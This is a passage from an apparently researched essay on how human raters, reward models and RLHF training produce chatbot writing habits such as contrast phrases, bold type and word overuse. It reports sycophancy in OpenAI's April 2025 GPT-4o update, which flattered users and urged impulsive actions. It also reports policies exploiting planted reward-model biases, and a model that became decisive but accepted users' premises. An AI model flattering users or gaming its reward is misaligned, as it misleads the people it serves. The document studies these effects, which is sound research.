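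A good judge should prefer the original when the contrast is needed, and the version with only Y when nothing in the context has raised X. Claude's average was 0.632 for needed contrasts and 0.630 for those that rejected an alternative nobody had raised. GPT-6.1-sol was closer to neutral, with an average of 0.519 for the second kind, but it also made almost no distinction between the two.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had also produced the labels. When instructed to follow the decision tree, it could sort needed contrasts from unneeded ones well enough for people to accept the result after review. But when it had to pick the better answer, the distinction had no visible effect on its choice, even though the judging criteria included relevance and concision. The problem seems to be what the judge weighs when it compares answers, more than what it can recognize.

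One of the answers, a commentary on the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title, said he was champion "not because he finally won" but because more than twenty years of effort had earned him redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning, and a team does become champion by winning the final. The judge noted that the sentence was "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

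### Instructions to be honest

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that models' habit of writing "not X but Y" is partly a side effect of teaching them to be honest. A writer can look careful by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it. This may come across as candor in one answer, but it becomes tiresome over a whole paper, and a rater who compares two short answers never sees that effect.

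UltraFeedback offers a way to test part of this idea. Each of its roughly 256,000 answers was written under a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful, honest or truthful, or to state a level of confidence. Because the choice was random, a difference in wording between the groups must come from the instruction. The table gives the odds that an answer contains each phrase, relative to answers written under the helpfulness instruction.

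| Phrase | Honest | State confidence | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| not only X but Y | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The instruction to be honest produced more contrasts that reject something and fewer that add one claim to another. Asking for a level of confidence did not increase any of the four, perhaps because writing "80% sure" leaves less need to show caution in other ways.

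The effect is causal, but it comes from prompting models from 2023, and training a model to be honest may work differently. The odds of being chosen in the same dataset, UltraFeedback, also count against the theory. GPT-4 graded these answers partly on honesty, yet answers with the forms that the honesty instruction encouraged were no more likely to be chosen: "rather than" had an odds ratio of 0.99, "not X but Y" 0.94 and "instead of" 0.92. The form that the instruction discouraged, "not only X but Y", had the highest odds ratio.

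GPT-4o wrote a critical review of each paper the language models drafted, and the original model then revised its paper in response. After revision, contrasts that decline a stronger claim rose from about 11% to 23% of the sampled uses in the Claude papers, and from 6% to 26% in GPT-6-sol's. The samples from 2019 papers and from GPT-4o's papers had none. This gives some indirect support to the idea that models respond to criticism by disowning claims they might seem to be making, although the study didn't test that explanation.

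The revisions also show that a model can use one form of the construction less often and another more often. In the papers based on 2019 titles, GPT-6-sol's revisions lowered the rate of "rather than" from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words and raised that of "X, not Y" from 1.23 to 1.77. After using Claude to draft some of their own manuscript, Zamaraeva and colleagues had to remove ten instances of "rather than" that it had introduced.

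### Two results from the same open model

Both teams looked for the training stage at which the habit appears, and both used Tülu 3, an open model of about 8 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage. After general training on text, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. It is then trained with DPO on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math.

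| | Mandarin answers (Peng and colleagues) | English papers (Zamaraeva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | *bushi X, ershi Y* | rather than |
| Material | answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts | papers from 45 titles of 2019 and 46 of 2026 |
| Unit | change in uses per 10,000 characters | uses per 1,000 words, 2019 titles / 2026 titles |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.019 | 0.04 / 0.44 |
| DPO | +0.154 | 0.09 / 0.22 |
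| Training on checkable problems | not tested | 0.04 / 0.21 |

DPO made the construction more common in Mandarin. It did the same in OLMo 2, and supervised fine-tuning also raised the rate in all five model families that Peng and colleagues examined. The rate did not rise consistently in English. DPO roughly doubled the rate of "rather than" for the 2019 titles and halved it for the 2026 titles.

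The two results conflict less than they appear to. The English rates come from only 20 to 30 uses at each stage, because Tülu 3 wrote papers of about 1,500 words when the prompt asked for 6,400, so a moderate rise or fall could easily go unnoticed. The Mandarin increase is tiny, at 0.154 extra uses per 10,000 characters, or about one more in every 65,000. Some of the other Mandarin changes also depend on how flawed output is handled. For example, the rise in OLMo 2 during supervised fine-tuning reverses when answers that were cut off are left out.

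More important, neither study found heavy use like that of the commercial models in Tülu 3. In the Mandarin study, ten of the 12 open checkpoints, taken from several stages of training, used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human reference and 2.4 to 8.7 in the commercial models. In English, Tülu 3 used "rather than" less often at every stage than the human-written 2026 papers did. DPO on this sort of public data may raise the rate slightly, but it doesn't produce heavy use.

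### Where the habit might come from

Boggia proposes two sources for the construction. One is the web text that models learn from first, which includes a lot of advertising and motivational writing with lines like "We do not sell products. We build experiences." The other is RLHF, which he thinks is probably decisive because raters tend to like answers that sound confident. He acknowledges that he inferred both sources without measuring them.

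Web copywriting can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o presumably learned from much the same web and used "rather than" no more than human researchers did in 2019. In the Mandarin study, the models trained only on general text used the construction less than their fine-tuned successors. But models now learn partly from web text that other models wrote, so a habit that began elsewhere could pass from one generation to the next through the training data. Oremus quotes the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, who calls this "a very vicious loop".

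Oremus also describes a theory based on the fact that models write one piece of a word at a time. After "This is", the theory goes, "not just" is a safer continuation than any particular description. The obvious description can then serve as X, which makes a more striking Y easier to reach. But every chatbot mentioned here writes one piece at a time, including GPT-4o and Tülu 3, which hardly used "rather than" in their papers. The theory might explain why the phrase is easy for a model to produce, but some other cause would have to explain why newer commercial models use it so much more often.

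Training on checkable problems fits the timing better. In Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y* (2026), Salvaggio imagines two friends working out which day they saw a strange dog by rejecting one possibility after another. It wasn't Thursday, because one of them was away, and it wasn't Wednesday, because they were walking to a party that was on Friday. Rewarding a model for solving math problems in writing makes the language that leads to correct answers more likely, and Salvaggio suspects that this is how "it's not X, it's Y" spread into other kinds of writing.

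The essay offers no measurements. The nearest parallel is Clark, Martin and Mahowald's *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), which reports that leading models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, such as nouns turned into verbs. The Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) reports that the three researchers attribute this to training for math, code and reasoning, which pushes models to pack in information. But the researchers didn't examine contrasts, which usually add words. The one direct test of Salvaggio's theory, the final stage of Tülu 3, showed no increase in "rather than". The test is weak because it found few uses of the phrase and covered only one open model.

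Preference data is the explanation with the most evidence, since human raters favored most forms of contrast at least slightly and several reward models did so even with edited pairs. But the preferences are modest and vary by phrase and judge, and the one open model that both teams followed through training on such data did not acquire the habit. Reward models trained on similar data could still have contributed to the habit in commercial systems if developers optimized against them much harder, or if their private data favors contrasts more strongly.

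Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish their preference data, reward models or copies of their chatbots from between training stages. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-6-sol doesn't help much, because their training text, the raters' instructions and the amount of training on checkable problems may all have changed. Zamaraeva and colleagues could not run older Claude models, so they don't know whether Anthropic's models picked up the phrase over the same period.

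The companies can find such causes when they look. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favor metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality.

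Contrasts would be harder to trace than goblins because they are common in ordinary prose and often appropriate. OpenAI's product manager for model behavior, Laurentia Romaniuk, told Oremus that ChatGPT uses them too often and that the company is working on it, but no company has published a comparable investigation. Outsiders could at least determine how preference data affects an open model. Peng and colleagues suggest training several copies of the same fine-tuned model with the same prompts and amount of training, changing only whether the preferred answers contain the construction, and repeating each run with different random seeds.

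## What human readers reward when the facts are held constant

A preference model might learn to favor confident or polished wording from the people who rated its training data, or it might develop a preference that people don't share. Studies of readers help distinguish between these possibilities and can show whether people reward wording at the expense of accuracy.

### Confident wording and missed errors

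In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Of the 1,500 texts, about 300 were in each of these four styles, and the rest had no style instruction. One group of crowd workers scored the texts for overall quality, and another marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of about 300 texts themselves.

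The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused the request.

| Style instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

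The assertive texts contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. Complex language made little difference to how many errors they marked.

This experiment doesn't strictly hold the facts constant, because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' checks partly correct for this, but they cover only about 50 to 60 texts per style, and the researchers could see each text's tone. The table also understates how many errors individual raters noticed, because an error counted fully only if most of a text's raters marked it, and counted as half if they tied. With four independent raters per text, the 21% in the row for no instruction would mean that each rater noticed about 30% of the errors.

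Part of the problem may be that raters form a general impression and let it influence their other judgments. In an earlier test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Irrelevant answers are no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves, but workers marked both faults more often in them. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Perceived assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assured.

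### Longer explanations and trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came closer to holding the facts constant. They asked 179 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. The answer to each question stayed the same, but the explanation varied. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the chatbot, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the chatbot was.

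People trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations more than short ones. The data comparing long and short explanations were 25 times more probable if length affected trust than if it did not.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, a participant would rate the correct one as more likely to be right 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbots' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

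Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the chatbot's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the chatbot. A long explanation might help an expert find the mistake in it, but a paid rater who judges answers on many subjects will often know as little about them as these participants did.

Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the chatbot's internal probability, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the chatbot's default explanations.

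Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI system's advice. Their average confidence in those decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with no explanation, 5.78 when the system explained its uncertainty and 5.70 when it explained its verdict. But confidence in one's own decision is different from trust in a chatbot's answer, and this experiment varied the kind of explanation, whereas Steyvers and colleagues varied the length.

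### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. Some versions were accurate, some contained deliberate factual errors, and some contained deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The major factual errors were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

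The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), and two language models. Wu and Aji turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table converts some of those ratings into expected win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
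|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats long answer with major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Short correct answer beats long answer with major factual errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Long answer with bad grammar beats long answer with major factual errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

Crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer with serious falsehoods to a short correct one, while the experts preferred the correct one. Both language models noticed major errors more reliably than the crowd did, but they penalized bad grammar more than falsehood. The experts did the opposite, and the crowd was close to neutral, so the claim in the paper's abstract that answers with factual errors did better than ungrammatical ones holds only for the language models.

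Asking crowd workers about accuracy alone did not help much. Their accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with major errors, which corresponds to choosing the correct answer 51% of the time.

The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Each version appeared in about 33 of those 200, so small differences between the versions' ratings mean little. The language models are from 2023, and newer ones may weigh grammar differently.

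### Words that chatbots overuse

Raters' tastes might also explain why chatbots use words like "underscore" so often. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue medical abstracts. The base model used the verb "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, while the version trained on instructions and human preferences used it 124.9 times.

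The researchers then had Llama write many versions of other abstracts and made 30 pairs of versions similar in length. In each pair, one version used many of the words the trained model favored and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the version with more of these words.

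The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%, the value that would indicate no preference. Its reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes that value.

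Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the habit. A 52.4% win rate is an odds ratio of 1.10. The formula for the ideal policy implies that this would multiply the odds of using such words by about 2.6 at β = 0.1, but "underscore" became 29 times as frequent. Either β was about 0.03 or something else contributed to the increase.

The word "nuanced" increased the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million, but participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, as "delve" does.

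### Hurried raters and careful ones

Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Reading two 100-word answers in that time would require a speed of 600 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary reading speed. The experts took about two minutes per comparison. They also differed from the crowd in education, so the study can't show whether education or time made them better at noticing errors.

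Some raters barely read the texts. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 of their 400 recruits for failing checks in which a sentence in the middle of a text told them to click a particular button, and another 18 for answering too fast, even though the minimum time allowed for skimming. By contrast, annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to choose between two long answers to a difficult query.

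*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow which parts of a text people read before choosing between answers. In about half of the trials, raters reread an answer, usually the one they ended up choosing. They rarely went back to the prompt. Raters agreed with each other more when they reread, but less when they took a long time, which may be because difficult pairs take longer to read.

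Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers flag unusually fast raters and avoid pay schemes that punish careful ones. Developers can also ask raters about parts of an answer, not only the whole. A single verdict on a whole text can hide a false sentence among true ones, and *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its source do not hold for its individual parts. In the study of long answers, annotators took only 9% longer when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked than when they just chose a winner. But more specific questions help only if raters check the facts, as the crowd's accuracy ratings show.

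Experts aren't always the right standard. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that expert and non-expert readers of creative writing value different things, with non-experts favoring elaborate but readable prose. Experts can identify false claims, but their dislike of ornate sentences may just reflect tastes that the intended audience doesn't share.

### Why a pleasing device becomes tiresome

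A rater compares two answers at a time, while a regular user may read thousands of answers from the same chatbot. An ordinary reward model scores each answer without any record of what the user has already read, so a phrase adds as much to the score the hundredth time the user sees it as the first.

Suppose a striking phrase adds one unit of pleasure the first time a reader meets it, and 0.1 less each time after that. By the 11th time it adds nothing, and by the 21st the annoyance has canceled all the earlier pleasure. A rater who sees it once would still be right to prefer the answer that contains it. Training on that choice would make all readers see the phrase more often.

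Overuse also makes a device less informative. If only careful writers bold their key points, bold type is a reason to expect a better answer. Once every answer has it, it no longer helps readers judge quality. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that people used to be too quick to link the quality of form with the quality of content, "and ChatGPT broke that".

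The French votes in *What Wins a Vote?* fit this account. When people voted after a single exchange, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning. When they voted after a longer conversation, the figure was 7.4%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. However, the advantage of emojis grew slightly in longer conversations. Users also chose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

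People can also like a style in individual texts and still dislike its overall effect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers routinely preferred the AI's version of their text to their own, and readers thought writers who used AI were more skilled. But AI assistance also made different writers seem more alike to readers. The writers objected to many of the distortions AI introduced, even though they had chosen the texts that contained them.

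None of these experiments had the same readers read many answers from one chatbot, which would be the most direct test. For contrasts, the closest evidence is the estimate of how many papers contain an annoying "rather than".

### Which tastes come from people

The bias against hedging is the one that reward models most plausibly inherited from human raters. Raters choose hedged texts less often, and crowd workers notice fewer errors in assertive ones. Reward models may still penalize hedging more than people do, since several penalize it almost regardless of whether they rate the answer as correct. The preference for contrasts could also come from people, because human raters favored "rather than" more than LLM judges did.

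Human raters also tend to favor structured answers, but some models favor them more strongly. Among the human choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the preferred answers to general questions had about three times as many headings as the rejected ones. The paper suggests that Markdown looked attractive on the raters' screens. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared two people with five newer LLM judges on 30 pairs of answers that had the same content, one with Markdown and one without. The people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o 53%, and the other four judges 73–97%. With only 60 human judgments, the true figure for people could be from about 45% to 70%, so the gap is clear only for the judges with the strongest preference.

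In the experiments with edited pairs, people preferred the reorganized answers about as strongly as the models did. People may value a clear arrangement of points more than formatting symbols, and some models may not distinguish between the two.

Both crowd workers and experts tended to prefer longer answers, but people rejected most of the answers that a language model had merely padded. A model that rewards padding has probably learned from people that long answers are good without learning why. LLM judges now differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favored expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise ones. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

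Other biases seem to originate in the models. Readers penalized added jargon much more than reward models did, and early LLM judges rated false answers above ungrammatical ones, while the experts did not. The reward for triple spaces between words is hard to trace to any human preference. More careful raters could reduce the biases that come from people, but would not necessarily remove the ones that come from the models, because a reward model can generalize incorrectly from good judgments.

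## What a model learns when it is trained on such a reward

A reward model's preference affects users only if it changes what a chatbot writes. Training experiments test this directly.

### Em dashes in finished models

Comparing models that companies have already released is much cheaper, but it doesn't show what caused their differences. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2.

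Freeburg argues that all these models learned from similar web text and that RLHF then amplified or suppressed the dash. The evidence is that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words and the fine-tuned version used none. But the base figure comes from ten samples, so it may reflect only about five dashes. Fine-tuning also includes training on example answers, so RLHF may not have caused the change. Nobody outside these companies knows whether their reward models favored dashes. The comparisons of contrast phrases across Tülu 3's checkpoints came closer to isolating the effect of the reward, since they could at least tie a change to one stage of training.

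In a training experiment, the researchers know the reward and can change it while leaving everything else alone.

### About 500 planted pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, after deleting samples that contained the format under study. They added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B, and measured its skew rate on 200 edited pairs per format.

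| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Approximate number | Skew rate for bold | Skew rate for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

A hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, but bold type needed more. The difference between 57.5% and 61% could be due to chance. The researchers describe the 57.5% as a significant bias that remained after the cleaning, but with 200 pairs it is barely distinguishable from 50%.

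The result is less surprising than "less than 1% of the data" suggests. If the cleaning worked as described, only the planted pairs gave evidence about the format, and all of them favored it. The training penalty for such a pair keeps falling as the reward model adds more points for the format, and without pairs that favor the other answer, nothing in the data limits how many points it adds. In ordinary preference data, thousands of pairs differ in formatting and many favor the plainer answer, so 500 consistent pairs would have less influence. The test pairs also closely resembled the planted ones, since the researchers made both by removing a format from an existing answer.

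What the experiment does establish is causation. The mixtures differed only in the planted pairs, so those pairs produced the preference.

### From the reward model to the answers

The researchers used a reward model with both biases to select answers and train policies. They planted bold pairs at 0.70% and list pairs at 1.40% for this model, so the "less than 1%" figure applies to the reward model experiments, not to the policies.

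Best-of-n sampling moderately increased the use of bold type and lists. When Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B wrote the drafts, the share of returned answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the drafts had been equal in every other way, choosing between two would have raised the share with bold type to 67%. But drafts also differ in many other ways that affect their scores, and drafts for the same prompt probably tend to share a format, which leaves fewer chances to choose one format over another.

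To study training, the researchers switched to a different fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, from an earlier project, that had been trained only to imitate example answers and rarely used bold type. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became a pair for DPO. One run used all the prompts at once. Another split them into three rounds, and in each round the latest policy wrote new answers and became the new reference model. A third run used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The last two rows of the table show models from earlier projects that started from the same model but used other reward models.

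| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, all prompts at once | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Earlier project, DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Earlier project, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by about 100 and the odds of a list by just over three. The reward model scored the same number of answers in the one-round and three-round runs, so the difference between the runs comes from the repeated sampling.

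A simple calculation suggests that each round of training gives the next one more bold answers to reward. A policy can learn to prefer bold type only from prompts where at least one draft has it. The starting model used bold type in 0.37% of its answers, so about 1.8% of prompts would have a bold answer among five independent drafts. The one-round run drew all its drafts from this model. After the first of three rounds, the policy was about as biased as the one-round model, which used bold type in 4.2% of its answers. At that rate, about 19% of prompts would have a bold draft in the second round. Drafts for the same prompt are not independent, so the true percentages are probably lower, but they still rise from one round to the next.

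Ordinary preference data may be enough to fill a chatbot's answers with bold type. The reward models in the earlier projects learned from larger collections of such data, and one of the resulting policies used bold type more often than the policy trained on planted bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the three-round run with the reward model that had no planted pairs, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 26.9% is due to the planting. When they ran one-round DPO on Meta's chat model, even the reward model without planted pairs increased the use of both formats.

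Higher formatting scores came with little improvement in reasoning. Over the three rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its accuracy on grade-school math rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its scores on harder math and on coding changed by less than a point. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, which rates answers higher when they contain lists and bold type, and the length correction does not adjust for this. Some of the gain in win rate may therefore come from formatting, although the answers could also have become more helpful in ways that math and coding tests don't measure.

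### A model that rewards its own arguments

Planting a bias in a reward shows that a policy will exploit it, but not what a policy would learn from a reward nobody has tampered with. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this with moral arguments in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well.

They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic solver to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. The policy, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion active parameters, argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The reward worked as follows:

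1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The same model, acting as an LLM judge, compares all 28 pairs in both orders. Its instructions list 15 aspects of a good argument, such as relevance and clarity, and tell it not to be swayed by length or by style beyond what those aspects require.
3. If the verdict changes when the answers swap places, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turns the verdicts into a score for each answer, and a penalty discourages answers that are long for their group.
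5. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it is below.

The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters. On pairs of arguments written by people, it picked the one the raters preferred in 78.5% of the cases where it reached a stable verdict, and in 93.3% where the raters' preference was strongest.

The policy went through the dilemmas twice, so the researchers could compare its early and late answers to the same prompts. Early answers tended to explore the dilemma, giving reasons with "because" and concessions with "though" and "even if", while later answers gave verdicts. "Must" and "should" became much more common, rising by about one standard deviation, and so did "thus", while "because" and the concessions declined. Sentences got shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists.

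Training changed the policy's style of argument more than its positions. Most features moved in the same direction under all five viewpoints, and the policy used less Kantian vocabulary even when prompted for a Kantian argument. It also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, so it did not simply drop its hedges.

To see whether the reward was responsible for these changes, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with a higher reward among the eight answers to a prompt. Across the features they tracked, this association had a correlation of 0.61 with how much the feature changed during training. "Must" and "should" had the strongest association with higher reward of any wording feature, and they became much more common. Of the features that changed consistently, half were clearly associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded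 direction.

That is a strong relationship, but it leaves many changes unexplained. Bullet points and echoes of the scholar's role assigned in the prompt both became more common, even though answers with more of them earned slightly lower rewards. Training adjusts the whole model at once, so a feature can spread because it accompanies something that raises the reward. For example, a policy that has learned to give firm advice may also use more bullet points because advice in its earlier training text was often bulleted. The association with reward is also only a correlation within each group of answers, so adding bullet points to an otherwise identical answer might have left its reward unchanged or even raised it.

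Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, although the length penalty had removed the reward's preference for longer ones. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven for the same prompt, so it did not discourage all eight from getting longer together.

A list of what a reward favors will therefore leave out some of what a policy trained on it does. A new habit in a chatbot also doesn't prove that the reward favored that habit.

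### What "decisive but pliable" means

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave the trained model three existing tests of moral judgment. The first presents dilemmas, with the two options in either order. The second uses requests for personal advice, including conflicts retold from the other party's side. The third asks for the moral of a fable and is the only one with a clear right answer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
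|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model is more decisive, committing to an answer more often and sticking to it when the options are reordered (first two rows). It is also pliable, because it still agrees with whoever tells the story and has become a little more willing to accept that person's premises (next two rows).

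The evidence that the model learned to be decisive is better than the evidence that it learned to be pliable. It was about as pliable before training, and it accepted the user's framing only slightly more often afterward. Acceptance is also hard to measure. The trained model graded its own answers for framing and indirectness. When a larger Gemma model graded the same answers, it marked the user's framing as accepted in 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both graders, but they clearly applied very different standards for what counts as acceptance.

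The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict adopts the user's premise because it is the easiest one available. An experiment without any training offers some support. With four worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of reordered dilemmas, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its advice. However, it also sided with the narrator in both versions of a conflict much less often (26.8%), so a model can be decisive without flattering the user.

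The experiment trained only this one small model and ran each setting once. The same shift toward "must" and "should" appeared in two variant runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But every run used the policy as its own judge, and a separate judge might have rewarded a different style.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

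The best-known case from a commercial chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had become noticeably eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such behavior affects more than the form of an answer, since telling someone that a bad plan is good changes its content.

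OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable answers.

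The company's checks missed this for several reasons:

- Its standard tests of the model's behavior gave good results, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

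OpenAI sided with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn approval will usually do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. Independent evidence had to come from people who judged the answers by another standard, as the expert testers did.

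Another factor was that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to the company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

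OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it's the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery the signal caused.

### How a rewarded habit spread to other modes

OpenAI's later investigation of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" identified a particular reward signal more clearly than the account of the GPT-4o update could. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and found that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The answers weren't edited to differ only in these words, so those that mentioned the creatures may also have been more playful throughout.

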